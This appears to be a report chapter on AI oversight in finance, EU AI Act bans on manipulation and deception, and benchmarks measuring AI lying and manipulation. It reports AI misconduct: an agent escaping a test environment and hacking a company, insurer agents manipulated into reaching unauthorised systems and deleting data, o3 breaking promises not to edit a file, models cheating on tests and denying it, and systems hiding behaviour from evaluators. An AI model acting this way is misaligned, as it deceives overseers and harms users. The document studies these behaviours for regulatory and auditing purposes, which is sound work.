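Banks have long had to manage the risks of automated models. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. According to its summary (Bank of England, 2026), participants said that agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, challenged the whole concept of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These were the firms' own views, and firms save money if they need fewer reviewers.

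Officials soon voiced similar doubts. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) thought retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its recommendations are not binding.

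The Financial Stability Board's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) describes six forms of human oversight. In one, a person approves every decision, which suits tasks where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving health insurance claims. In the others, people step in periodically or when needed, respond to alerts from the AI, set limits on the system's autonomy, halt it with a kill switch, or hear customers' appeals. The firm and its responsible individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring.

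The draft also has sensible advice about the overseers. It defines meaningful oversight as having enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and "incentive" covers the motivation that Article 26 leaves out. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. It also says firms should investigate people who approve everything an AI agent recommends, and patterns of overrides that suggest a serious fault in the agent. These checks cover both ends of the table of criteria above, although the draft sets no figure for missed errors or wrongful reversals.

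The final version, published on 15 October, recommends more human involvement than the draft did. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the FSB now wants more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", saying that they do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Policymakers had become more worried since the draft, partly because an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final guidance in which a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into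 trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

So the regulators doubt the value of reviewing every output, but they still want a person involved at the risky points. A trigger for human approval is a form of selective review and has the same weakness. The June draft mentions approval for transactions above a certain value. If a bank sets the trigger at €10,000, an agent that pays out €12,000 in 20 instalments of €600 never triggers approval, so the bank also needs a limit on total payments.

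Overall accountability has an advantage over the loan officer's signature because it places responsibility with people who can change the staffing, the screen or the tool. This partly addresses Green's complaint about blame, but it catches no errors by itself. Bauer points out that outsiders can observe procedure, such as whether a firm assigned and trained someone, but that procedure is a poor proxy for the ability to override. An executive who is responsible for a million automated decisions and has only a report of completed training and reviews is in much the same position as the officer who sees only a score. She could also ask for the share of wrong outputs that her staff catch and the share of correct ones that they reverse, and a regulator could ask her for both.

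## What counts as a threat, deception or manipulation

A chatbot that sells a bank's loans may tell customers only accurate things and still frighten or pressure them into borrowing more than they can repay. Checking its answers for errors, as a loan officer does when reviewing scores, would not catch this. The bank's staff and auditors also have to know what counts as a threat, deception or manipulation, and legal instruments define these words differently or not at all.

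Much of the European wording goes back to ethics guidelines that an expert group advising the European Commission published in April 2019. The group wrote that AI systems "should not unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". Pratesi and Straccia's research handbook entry, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, places this sentence under the principle of respect for human autonomy, from which the group also derived the need for human oversight.

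The guidelines were not binding. Two of the six verbs, "deceive" and "manipulate", reappear in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. "Coerce" has no clause of its own, and the other three verbs have no counterpart there. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that distort people's behaviour even if nobody intended them to.

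### Three wrongs and their lawful relatives

A threat is an attempt to make a person comply by saying that harm will follow if they don't. A warning also mentions harm, but the speaker is passing on information and would not cause the harm to get their way. "Sign today or we will tell your employer about your debts" is a threat, while "This loan will cost you €40 a month more if rates rise by a point" is a warning.

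Threats and predictions are hardest to tell apart when the speaker controls the harm. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the US Supreme Court allowed employers to predict that a plant may close if staff vote for a union, but only if the prediction rests on objective facts and concerns consequences beyond the employer's control. Under the ruling, an employer who hints at closing the plant on its own initiative, without economic necessity, is making a threat. An auditor could likewise check who controls the harm that a chatbot predicts and what facts support the prediction.

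Deception means causing or trying to cause a false belief. An error can leave a customer with the same false belief, so a single output rarely shows which occurred. If a lender's chatbot says early repayment is free when it costs €200, its data may have been out of date, or training may have reinforced the claim because it sells loans. A larger sample helps distinguish the two: if about half of the chatbot's wrong statements about costs are too high and half too low, they look like errors, but if 95 in 100 are too low, something is probably rewarding understatement.

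Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a generative model's incidental false statement may fall outside the ban on deception. This applies particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limits, has built in safeguards, and does not intend the system for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

Manipulation means influencing someone's choice by bypassing or impairing their ability to decide for themselves. Persuasion leaves that ability intact, even if it appeals to emotion as well as reason. To identify persuasion, the European Commission looks for openness, consent, respect for other laws, and mutual benefit. A company that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, in order to help them, is persuading, while one that does so secretly and offers a more expensive product when they are most likely to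 buy is manipulating. Benefit seems the least reliable of these signs, since a chatbot could trick a smoker into quitting and the smoker would still benefit.

Writers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) notes that definitions vary between medicine, politics and law, but finds deception or trickery common to them. The AI Act is broader, because Recital 29, which explains the ban, includes techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist" (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A chatbot that openly begs a lonely user to stay may therefore be manipulative under the Act.

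### Whether a machine has to mean it

Definitions conflict most over intent. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2024) does not require intent and defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth.

Ward and colleagues think a machine can have intent in a functional sense. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells customers that only two loans remain at the current rate. If it stops saying this to customers who already believe it, it was probably saying it to make customers believe it. A sceptic can reply that this describes a pattern of behaviour, and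 that real intent requires some understanding of what other people believe.

The AI Act avoids most of this dispute, although Article 5(1)(a) is awkwardly worded. The word "purposefully" suggests that manipulation must be intended, but the phrase "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour suggests that intent is unnecessary. Under the European Commission's broad reading, a technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed or objectively aims to undermine free choice, and the system itself can have that aim. A model may have learned to manipulate from its training data, or because the people who scored its answers rated manipulative ones higher.

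A company could contest the Commission's reading in court, because it does not bind judges. Under Recital 29, nobody needs to intend significant harm, but intending harm is different from intending to manipulate. The recital also says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the cause lies outside the system and beyond the company's control, which suggests that intention can matter. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the announcement on the Commission's website, reserves authoritative interpretation for the EU Court of Justice.

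In practice, foreseeability may matter more than intent. The Commission would not treat incidental manipulation as a purposeful technique if the provider had taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm. Auditors can check what a provider tested for, what complaints it received and what it changed afterwards, even if they can't establish the chatbot's intent.

In one of the Commission's examples, which bears directly on oversight, a system learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission considers this deceptive, and possibly prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely. The harm would fall on later users rather than on the deceived evaluators, but the ban covers harm to "another person". The deception would also have changed a decision if the evaluators approved a system they would otherwise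 have rejected.

### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

The ban on harmful manipulation has applied to both providers and deployers since 2 February 2025. It carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A practice is banned only if it meets every element of the prohibition. Suppose the bank's chatbot shows customers a ten-minute countdown for an offer that does not expire.

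1. **Technique.** The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal one works outside conscious awareness, like an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. The false countdown is deceptive.
2. **Objective or effect.** The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or does so in fact. If the bank's designers wanted hasty signatures, that was the objective. If the chatbot came up with countdowns by itself, the effect is enough.
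3. **Impaired informed choice.** The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. Ten minutes may not be long enough to compare lenders.
4. **A decision not otherwise taken.** The customer signs, and would not have signed without the countdown.
5. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to the customer, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

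For the third element, the European Commission borrows the "average consumer" standard from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. An authority would ask how the countdown affects an average member of the targeted group. This standard works badly when a chatbot tailors its messages to each person, so the Commission also allows authorities to consider the effect on specific individuals.

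The fourth element depends on what customers would have chosen without the countdown, which nobody observed. The bank could estimate the countdown's effect by showing it to a random half of its customers. If 20 per cent sign with the countdown and 12 per cent without it, about eight in every hundred customers shown it signed because of it, although nobody can tell which eight. The Commission considers it enough that the technique is capable of distorting decisions, as in consumer law. The text of the Act is stricter, because it refers to a technique "thereby causing" people to take a decision, and a court may hold authorities to that wording.

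The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, the vulnerability of the people affected, and how effects add up over time. A customer who takes on €9,000 of debt and then loses her flat has probably suffered significant harm, while one who pays €60 more than a competitor would have charged probably has not.

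These details come from the draft that the Commission approved in February 2025. The adopted version, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) covers people whose age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" makes them easier to exploit. A system breaks the rule if it exploits such a vulnerability in a way that materially distorts the person's behaviour, or aims to, and that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else. The rule does not require a deceptive or manipulative technique, or proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The European Commission says this proof is not required because the vulnerability already reduces that ability. So the bank's chatbot could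 state every cost of an expensive loan correctly and still break the rule by pressing someone desperate to take it.

The social and economic category includes people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission thinks it may also include people who are temporarily unemployed or have too much debt. A bank tool that steers people in arrears towards the bank's most expensive loans could therefore fall under the ban. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting it could still breach Article 5(1)(a).

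The boundary is less clear when a system infers who is poor. The Commission's example is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in serious financial trouble. The Commission excludes targeting by broad traits, such as the make of someone's phone or how often they travel. A model given enough of these traits could find much the same people. An auditor would learn more from checking who received the advertisements than from reading the list of inputs.

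According to the Commission, unintended bias against poor people is not automatically exploitation. It becomes exploitation if the provider or deployer knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and does not correct it. A bank that measures its outcomes, finds such discrimination and does nothing may therefore be in a worse position than a bank that never measured them.

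### Threats under other laws

Neither prohibition mentions threats. The Commission briefly mentions coercion as something that can distort behaviour, and gives the example of a care robot that forces an older person to take part in activities. Article 5(1)(b) can therefore cover some coercion of vulnerable people. For everyone else, an open and truthful threat is a breach only if it also counts as a manipulative technique, and it is doubtful that it does.

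Other laws fill much of this gap. Section 240 of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence to force someone to act by threatening appreciable harm, if using the threat for that purpose is reprehensible. A creditor may therefore threaten to sue for a real debt, but not to reveal the debtor's affair. EU consumer law prohibits aggressive commercial practices, including harassment and coercion.

In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), the English Court of Appeal allowed a harassment claim over computer-generated threats to proceed. British Gas had kept billing Lisa Ferguson after she moved to another supplier. It sent her letters threatening to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit agencies, although she owed nothing and had repeatedly told the company so. British Gas argued, among other things, that she need not have taken the letters as seriously as letters from a person,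 because a computer had generated them. The court rejected this argument because people had programmed the computer and were responsible for what went into it. This reasoning does not depend on whether the software could intend anything. Applying it to a chatbot whose words nobody wrote would be a further step, but the company deploying the chatbot still chose to put it in front of customers.

### Rules with a different design

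Article 50 of the AI Act (Osborne Clarke's consolidated version) requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), though Mayer Brown (2026) gives 2 December as the date for watermarking. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* points out that the exception for obvious cases is limited in scope, so companies should not rely on it too much.

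An auditor can check whether a chatbot is labelled as AI without knowing anyone's intentions or proving harm. But the label is meant to prevent only one false belief, that the customer is talking to a person. Krook cites research in which some users still believed a chatbot was human after being told it wasn't, and argues that labels can even increase trust. The Commission says disclosure reduces the risk of deception but does not rule out a breach of Article 5.

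The July 2026 regulation added two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the February 2025 guidelines do not cover these bans. Unlike the ban on manipulation, they apply to a type of output, so nobody has to prove a distorted decision or significant harm. Under the regulation itself, a provider whose system was not built for such material breaches the ban only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. For manipulation, the comparable test appears mainly in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

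The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and cyber offence. The code is concerned with the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It lists persuasion as a means alongside deception, so a company can't dismiss the risk by showing that its model only gives people arguments. The code covers what a model is capable of, so signatories must assess the risk even if nobody has been harmed yet. A chatbot that ruins one customer is not the kind of case the code is meant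 to address.

The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that five Chinese government bodies published interim measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures cover systems that simulate human personality and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence among the risks behind the measures. The draft that the internet regulator released for comment in December 2025 also covered adults. It would have prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users'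 mental health and required companion services to let users leave without obstruction.

California's companion chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), relies mainly on disclosure and safety procedures and does not ban manipulation as such. The governor approved it in October 2025, and Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes it as the first US law on such chatbots. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot is human, the operator must say clearly that it is not. Operators also need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law firm ZwillGen notes that operators have extra duties when the user is a minor, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Under the California Legislature's *Cal SB243 Companion Chatbots*,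 people who suffer injury because an operator broke the law can sue without waiting for an authority to act.

US consumer protection law is older and more general. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choice. The agency doesn't have to prove intent or significant harm. To prove unfairness, it must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

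| Rule | What it targets | Must anyone intend it? | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative and deceptive techniques | No, on the Commission's reading | Significant harm, at least reasonably likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting listed vulnerabilities | No, on the Commission's reading | Significant harm, at least reasonably likely |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Missing notices and marks | No | No |
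| EU code of practice | Model capabilities | No | Risk on a large scale |
| China's measures | Content for minors on human-like services | Not for content that could harm them | Possible harm |
| California's SB 243 | Missing notices and safety procedures | No | Only to sue for an injury |
| US law on deception | Misleading and material claims | No | No |

### Five hard cases

Suppose the bank's chatbot truthfully tells a customer that the bank's €10,000 loan has the lowest monthly payment in town. The payment is €127, against €208 at a rival bank. Both charge 9 per cent, but the bank's loan runs for ten years and the rival's for five, so the customer will pay about €2,750 more in total. The AI Act covers misleading as well as false information, and the European Commission notes that accurate facts can mislead because of how they are presented. If the chatbot does not mention the total, the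 first four elements may well be present. Whether €2,750 is significant harm depends on the customer's means. A claim would be easier to make under consumer law in both the EU and the United States, because a material and misleading impression is enough.

A companion app that pleads when its user says goodbye is harder to classify. "Please don't go, I'll be so lonely" hides nothing, apart from whatever it falsely implies about the app's feelings, but it may still work on someone who can't resist it. The Commission says the ban may apply to a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may cause significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour, but not to one that is merely engaging and does not create unhealthy attachment. A single plea may keep the user for five more minutes, and the harm, if there is any, comes from hundreds of them. Recital 29 counts harm that accumulates over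 time, but Krook doubts that the Act will prevent the damage that long conversations can do over months or years. If the user is 13, Article 5(1)(b) makes the case easier. California's law would require a notice that the companion is not human, which does not address the plea. The Chinese draft addressed it most directly by requiring apps to let people leave, which an auditor can test.

A debt collector's chatbot writes, "If you do not pay by Friday, we will take you to court." This is a threat as defined here because the collector controls the harm and wants the debtor to comply. It is usually lawful if the debt is real. The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits collectors from threatening action that they cannot legally take or do not intend to take. The EU directive's list of factors for judging aggressive practices mentions only action that "cannot legally be taken", so in the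 EU a bluff would have to count as a misleading statement instead. The relevant intention is the company's, and its records provide evidence of it. If the chatbot announced 10,000 lawsuits last year and the collector filed 150, most of the announcements were probably bluffs. Even an honest announcement can become harassment if the chatbot sends it 40 times a day.

When a user asks a chatbot to play a blackmailer in a detective story, the villain's threats are part of the fiction. The user consented, knows who is speaking, and has nothing to fear. The Commission similarly accepts a language course that openly uses subliminal techniques if users give informed consent. But consent to a story does not cover its effects outside the story. Krook describes a British man whose chatbot reassured him about his plan to kill the Queen and told him they would be together forever afterwards. Article 5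 has no exception for fiction, so the test is whether the system distorted a real decision.

Whether a white lie deceives depends on who hears it. If a user asks a chatbot to tell her that her speech is brilliant, whatever its real assessment, she will probably not form a false belief. If she asks it to write to her aunt that she loves a jumper she has already given away, the letter will deceive the aunt. No significant harm is likely, so the AI Act does not apply, but the letter would break a flat rule that AI must not deceive, such as the one in Reif's list. Company codes can be stricter than the law here. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026, they should not tell even white lies of their own, but they may role-play and make other statements that both sides know to be insincere. Helping a user write the letter to her aunt is a separate question,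 because the user is then the one making the assertion.

### The dispute over the harm threshold

Critics object that the harm threshold lets most manipulation through. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for the two prohibitions as high and partly subjective. Small losses spread over many people can fall below it. If the false countdown makes a million customers overpay by €5 each, the bank gains €5 million and nobody suffers significant harm. The Commission counts the number of victims as a factor, but also says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. Slow psychological harm is also a problem because it is hard to measure and to separate from the effects of other things in a person's life.

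Defenders of the threshold reply that without it the Act would ban ordinary advertising. Advertisers often appeal to vanity or fear, and a provision with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover would make companies nervous about any AI that does the same. Without the threshold, the ban would also cover some useful deception, such as the European Commission's examples of simulated phishing messages that train staff to recognise fraud and a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Recital 29 already protects lawful medical treatment and common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising.

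The defenders are right that the Act needs some limit, but that limit need not be significant harm. EU consumer law has no such threshold, as the Commission acknowledges, and advertising has continued under it for two decades. The test in that law is whether a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, and it allows the usual exaggerations. A similar test with lower fines could have covered the countdown.

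The threshold matters partly because other laws cover much, but not all, of what falls below it. Consumer law covers the bank's customers, data protection law restricts manipulation that relies on personal data, and the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But if an employer's scheduling assistant plays on a warehouse worker's guilt to make her take extra shifts, she is not a consumer and the assistant is not an online platform. If she loses a few evenings and some sleep, Article 5 probably does not apply either. She would have to rely on employment law, which differs between member states, or on data protection law if the assistant used her personal data.

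## How deception and manipulation by AI are measured

To fine the bank over its chatbot under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, an authority would need evidence of a deceptive or manipulative technique, a distorted and less informed decision, and significant harm. Researchers have built tests relevant to the first two, but mostly to compare AI models rather than enforce a law. Harm is harder to test for because inflicting it in an experiment would be unethical.

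### What a test has to establish

Suppose a consumer group asks the AI model behind a bank's chatbot 500 questions about loans, and 40 of the answers understate the cost of early repayment. The bank could reply that its chatbot uses a different version of the model, with its own instructions and current prices. The group therefore has to test the system that customers use, or show that the differences don't affect the results.

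The group also has to show what the 40 answers prove. US law on deceptive practices does not require intent, so misleading answers about a price may be nearly enough to prove a violation. Under the AI Act, the group would have to rule out that the answers were incidental mistakes. To show that they changed anyone's decision, it would need a randomised comparison like the one for the false countdown, because people who choose to use the chatbot may have wanted larger loans anyway. To claim that 8 per cent of customers' questions get a misleading answer, the group would need test questions that resemble the ones customers ask.

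| Method | What researchers observe | Score | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for lying | Whether a model under pressure contradicts its own neutral answers | Share of scenarios with a contradiction | A deceptive technique |
| Comparison with logs | Whether a model's account of its work matches the record | Share of false accounts | Deception of staff or evaluators |
| Scoring of replies | Guilt, flattery, false urgency and similar patterns | Share of replies with a pattern | A manipulative technique |
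| Randomised trial | What people believe and do after a conversation | Difference from a control group | Changed behaviour; a decision not otherwise taken |
| Simulated scenario | Whether a model makes threats in an invented situation | Share of runs with a threat | That the behaviour was foreseeable |

### Telling a lie from a mistake

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from error by first establishing how a model answers when it has no reason to answer differently. The paper calls this answer the model's belief, meaning only that the model gives it consistently. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts this belief and is meant to be accepted as true.

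The benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, each built around a fact that someone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test runs as follows:

1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", a situation in which an honest answer conflicts with the task. For example, the model's instructions contain an awkward fact about a company and encourage it to tell customers a different story.
2. They ask about the same fact three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
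3. A second AI model, the judge, reduces each answer to a definite claim, or records that the answer was too vague to contain one.
4. A program compares the claims. A contradiction between the pressured answer and the belief counts as a lie. A separate comparison of the belief with the truth measures accuracy.

If the bank's chatbot tells customers that early repayment is free but answers "€200" when asked neutrally, it has lied in this sense. If it answers "free" both times, its information is probably wrong.

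Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the scenarios, GPT-4o in 45 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more often. The team also ran each scenario ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied in any run, which raised GPT-4o's figure to 63 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 42 per cent. The repeated test is more relevant to a bank whose chatbot answers the same question thousands of times.

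These percentages don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build the benchmark, the prompt writers tested their prompts on older models such as GPT-4o mini and looked for ones that worked. In most categories, 15 to 25 per cent of the prompts ask for the falsehood directly, and in the disinformation category about half do. A model that writes a false press release on request has contradicted its belief, but it hasn't deceived the user who asked for it, though it could deceive the release's readers.

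Newer models do much better. A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, since superseded, avoided lying in 95 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering. The test is not much use for ranking models if nearly all of them score this high.

The same post objects that the public ranking counts everything except a lie as a success. In the original results, for example, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13 per cent of the scenarios, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it gave an honest answer in only 14 per cent, against 48 per cent for Claude. In the rest it was evasive or had no consistent belief. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its developers defended the choice by arguing that a model that always evades tells no lies. That is reasonable for a measure of lying, but a borrower who asks what a loan costs and gets an evasive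 answer has not been treated honestly. An auditor should ask for separate figures for honest, evasive and false answers.

The benchmark also counts only explicit falsehoods, so the chatbot that truthfully advertises the lowest monthly payment in town but leaves out the higher total cost would score as honest.

The benchmark also does not test intent. Its designers wrote the scenarios so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, and inferred intent from that. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, that came closer to testing a model's reasons. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy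 then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although it could complete its task only by editing that file. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87 per cent of cases after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9 per cent after learning that it rewarded honesty. This is close to the functional idea of intent that Ward and colleagues proposed, because the behaviour largely disappears when the researchers remove the reason for it.

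A log can replace the neutral questions when the issue is what the model itself has done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks on which they could cheat. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. An auditor at the bank could similarly compare an AI agent's reports with its log. If the agent reports that it checked an applicant's payslip but the log shows that it never opened the file, the report is false, though the log alone can't establish whether the agent lied or lost track of what it had done.

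### Scoring replies for manipulative patterns

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models for "dark patterns", design features that steer users against their own intentions. It gave 14 models 660 prompts meant to elicit six categories of dark pattern, and three of those models graded every reply. On average, 48 per cent of the replies contained the pattern being tested, with individual models ranging from 30 to 61 per cent. The models are now outdated, so the categories are of more lasting interest than the scores.

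"Sneaking", where a model changes the meaning of a text it was asked to summarise or rephrase, appeared in 79 per cent of the relevant replies. Sycophancy, defined here as even slight dishonesty that reinforces what the user already thinks, appeared in 13 per cent. Another category, "harmful generation", includes replies such as advice on committing crimes, which may be dangerous but need not manipulate the user. The 48 per cent average therefore combines categories that raise different legal questions, and an auditor would have to assess each one separately.

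The "user retention" category is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers feigned friendship, such as a chatbot that talks as if it were a person who cares about the user, but it doesn't test what happens when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that the apps responded to roughly four in ten with a tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In the paper's experiments, the most effective of these replies kept people chatting up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. An auditor can easily repeat the farewell test by saying goodbye to an app many times and counting the replies that use such tactics.

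Google DeepMind used a similar measure in a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). An AI grader checked replies from the company's Gemini 3 Pro for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. When the researchers told the model to use such cues in conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, the figure was 8.8 per cent.

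A count like this could help prove that a system uses a manipulative technique. The difference between the two figures also matters for the word "purposefully" in Article 5, because it separates what the operator asked for from what the model does by itself. If the bank instructs the chatbot to create a sense of urgency, though, those instructions are better evidence than any benchmark. A count of cues also cannot show that anyone gave in to them.

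### Measuring the effect on people

Researchers need human participants to measure how much a model changes people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a trial in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, a persuasive conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on average. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

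Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point. Instructing the model to give facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, but it also made some models less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims were probably a by-product of the instruction and not the reason it worked, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

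A 9-point shift in belief doesn't by itself show whether anything improper caused it. Someone persuaded by accurate evidence has made a better-informed choice. If more than a third of the claims were wrong, her choice was less informed, but the shift might be just as large.

People are poor judges of whether they have been deceived or manipulated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Someone therefore has to check the claims a bank's chatbot makes, because a survey in which customers say they felt well informed doesn't show that those claims were true.

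In the same experiments, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, mainly because it could produce far more claims in the time available. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. This is good evidence of decisions that people would not otherwise have taken, but giving to a children's charity is not significant harm.

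The DeepMind study matches the AI Act most closely because it examined both manipulation and its results. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group talked with Gemini when it had a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate, another when it had only the hidden goal, and a control group read cards that argued for one side. The first three rows of the table show how many of those who initially leaned the other way changed sides. The last row shows how many staked bonus money on their chosen investment. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

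| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed preferred investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Staked bonus money on the investment | 62% | 60% | 52% |

The difference between 65 and 35 per cent includes whatever people gain from being able to ask questions, as well as any effect of manipulation, because the control group had no conversation at all. Comparing the two AI groups isolates the instruction to manipulate, and the difference in changed preferences between them was statistically significant only for supplements. Even this comparison is imperfect, since the model used some manipulative cues without being told to. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so a trial in London may be poor evidence about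 customers in Delhi.

More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of belief, while attacks on an out-group correlated with more. These correlations do not establish cause, because the model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting. They are still a reason not to substitute a count of manipulative cues for a trial.

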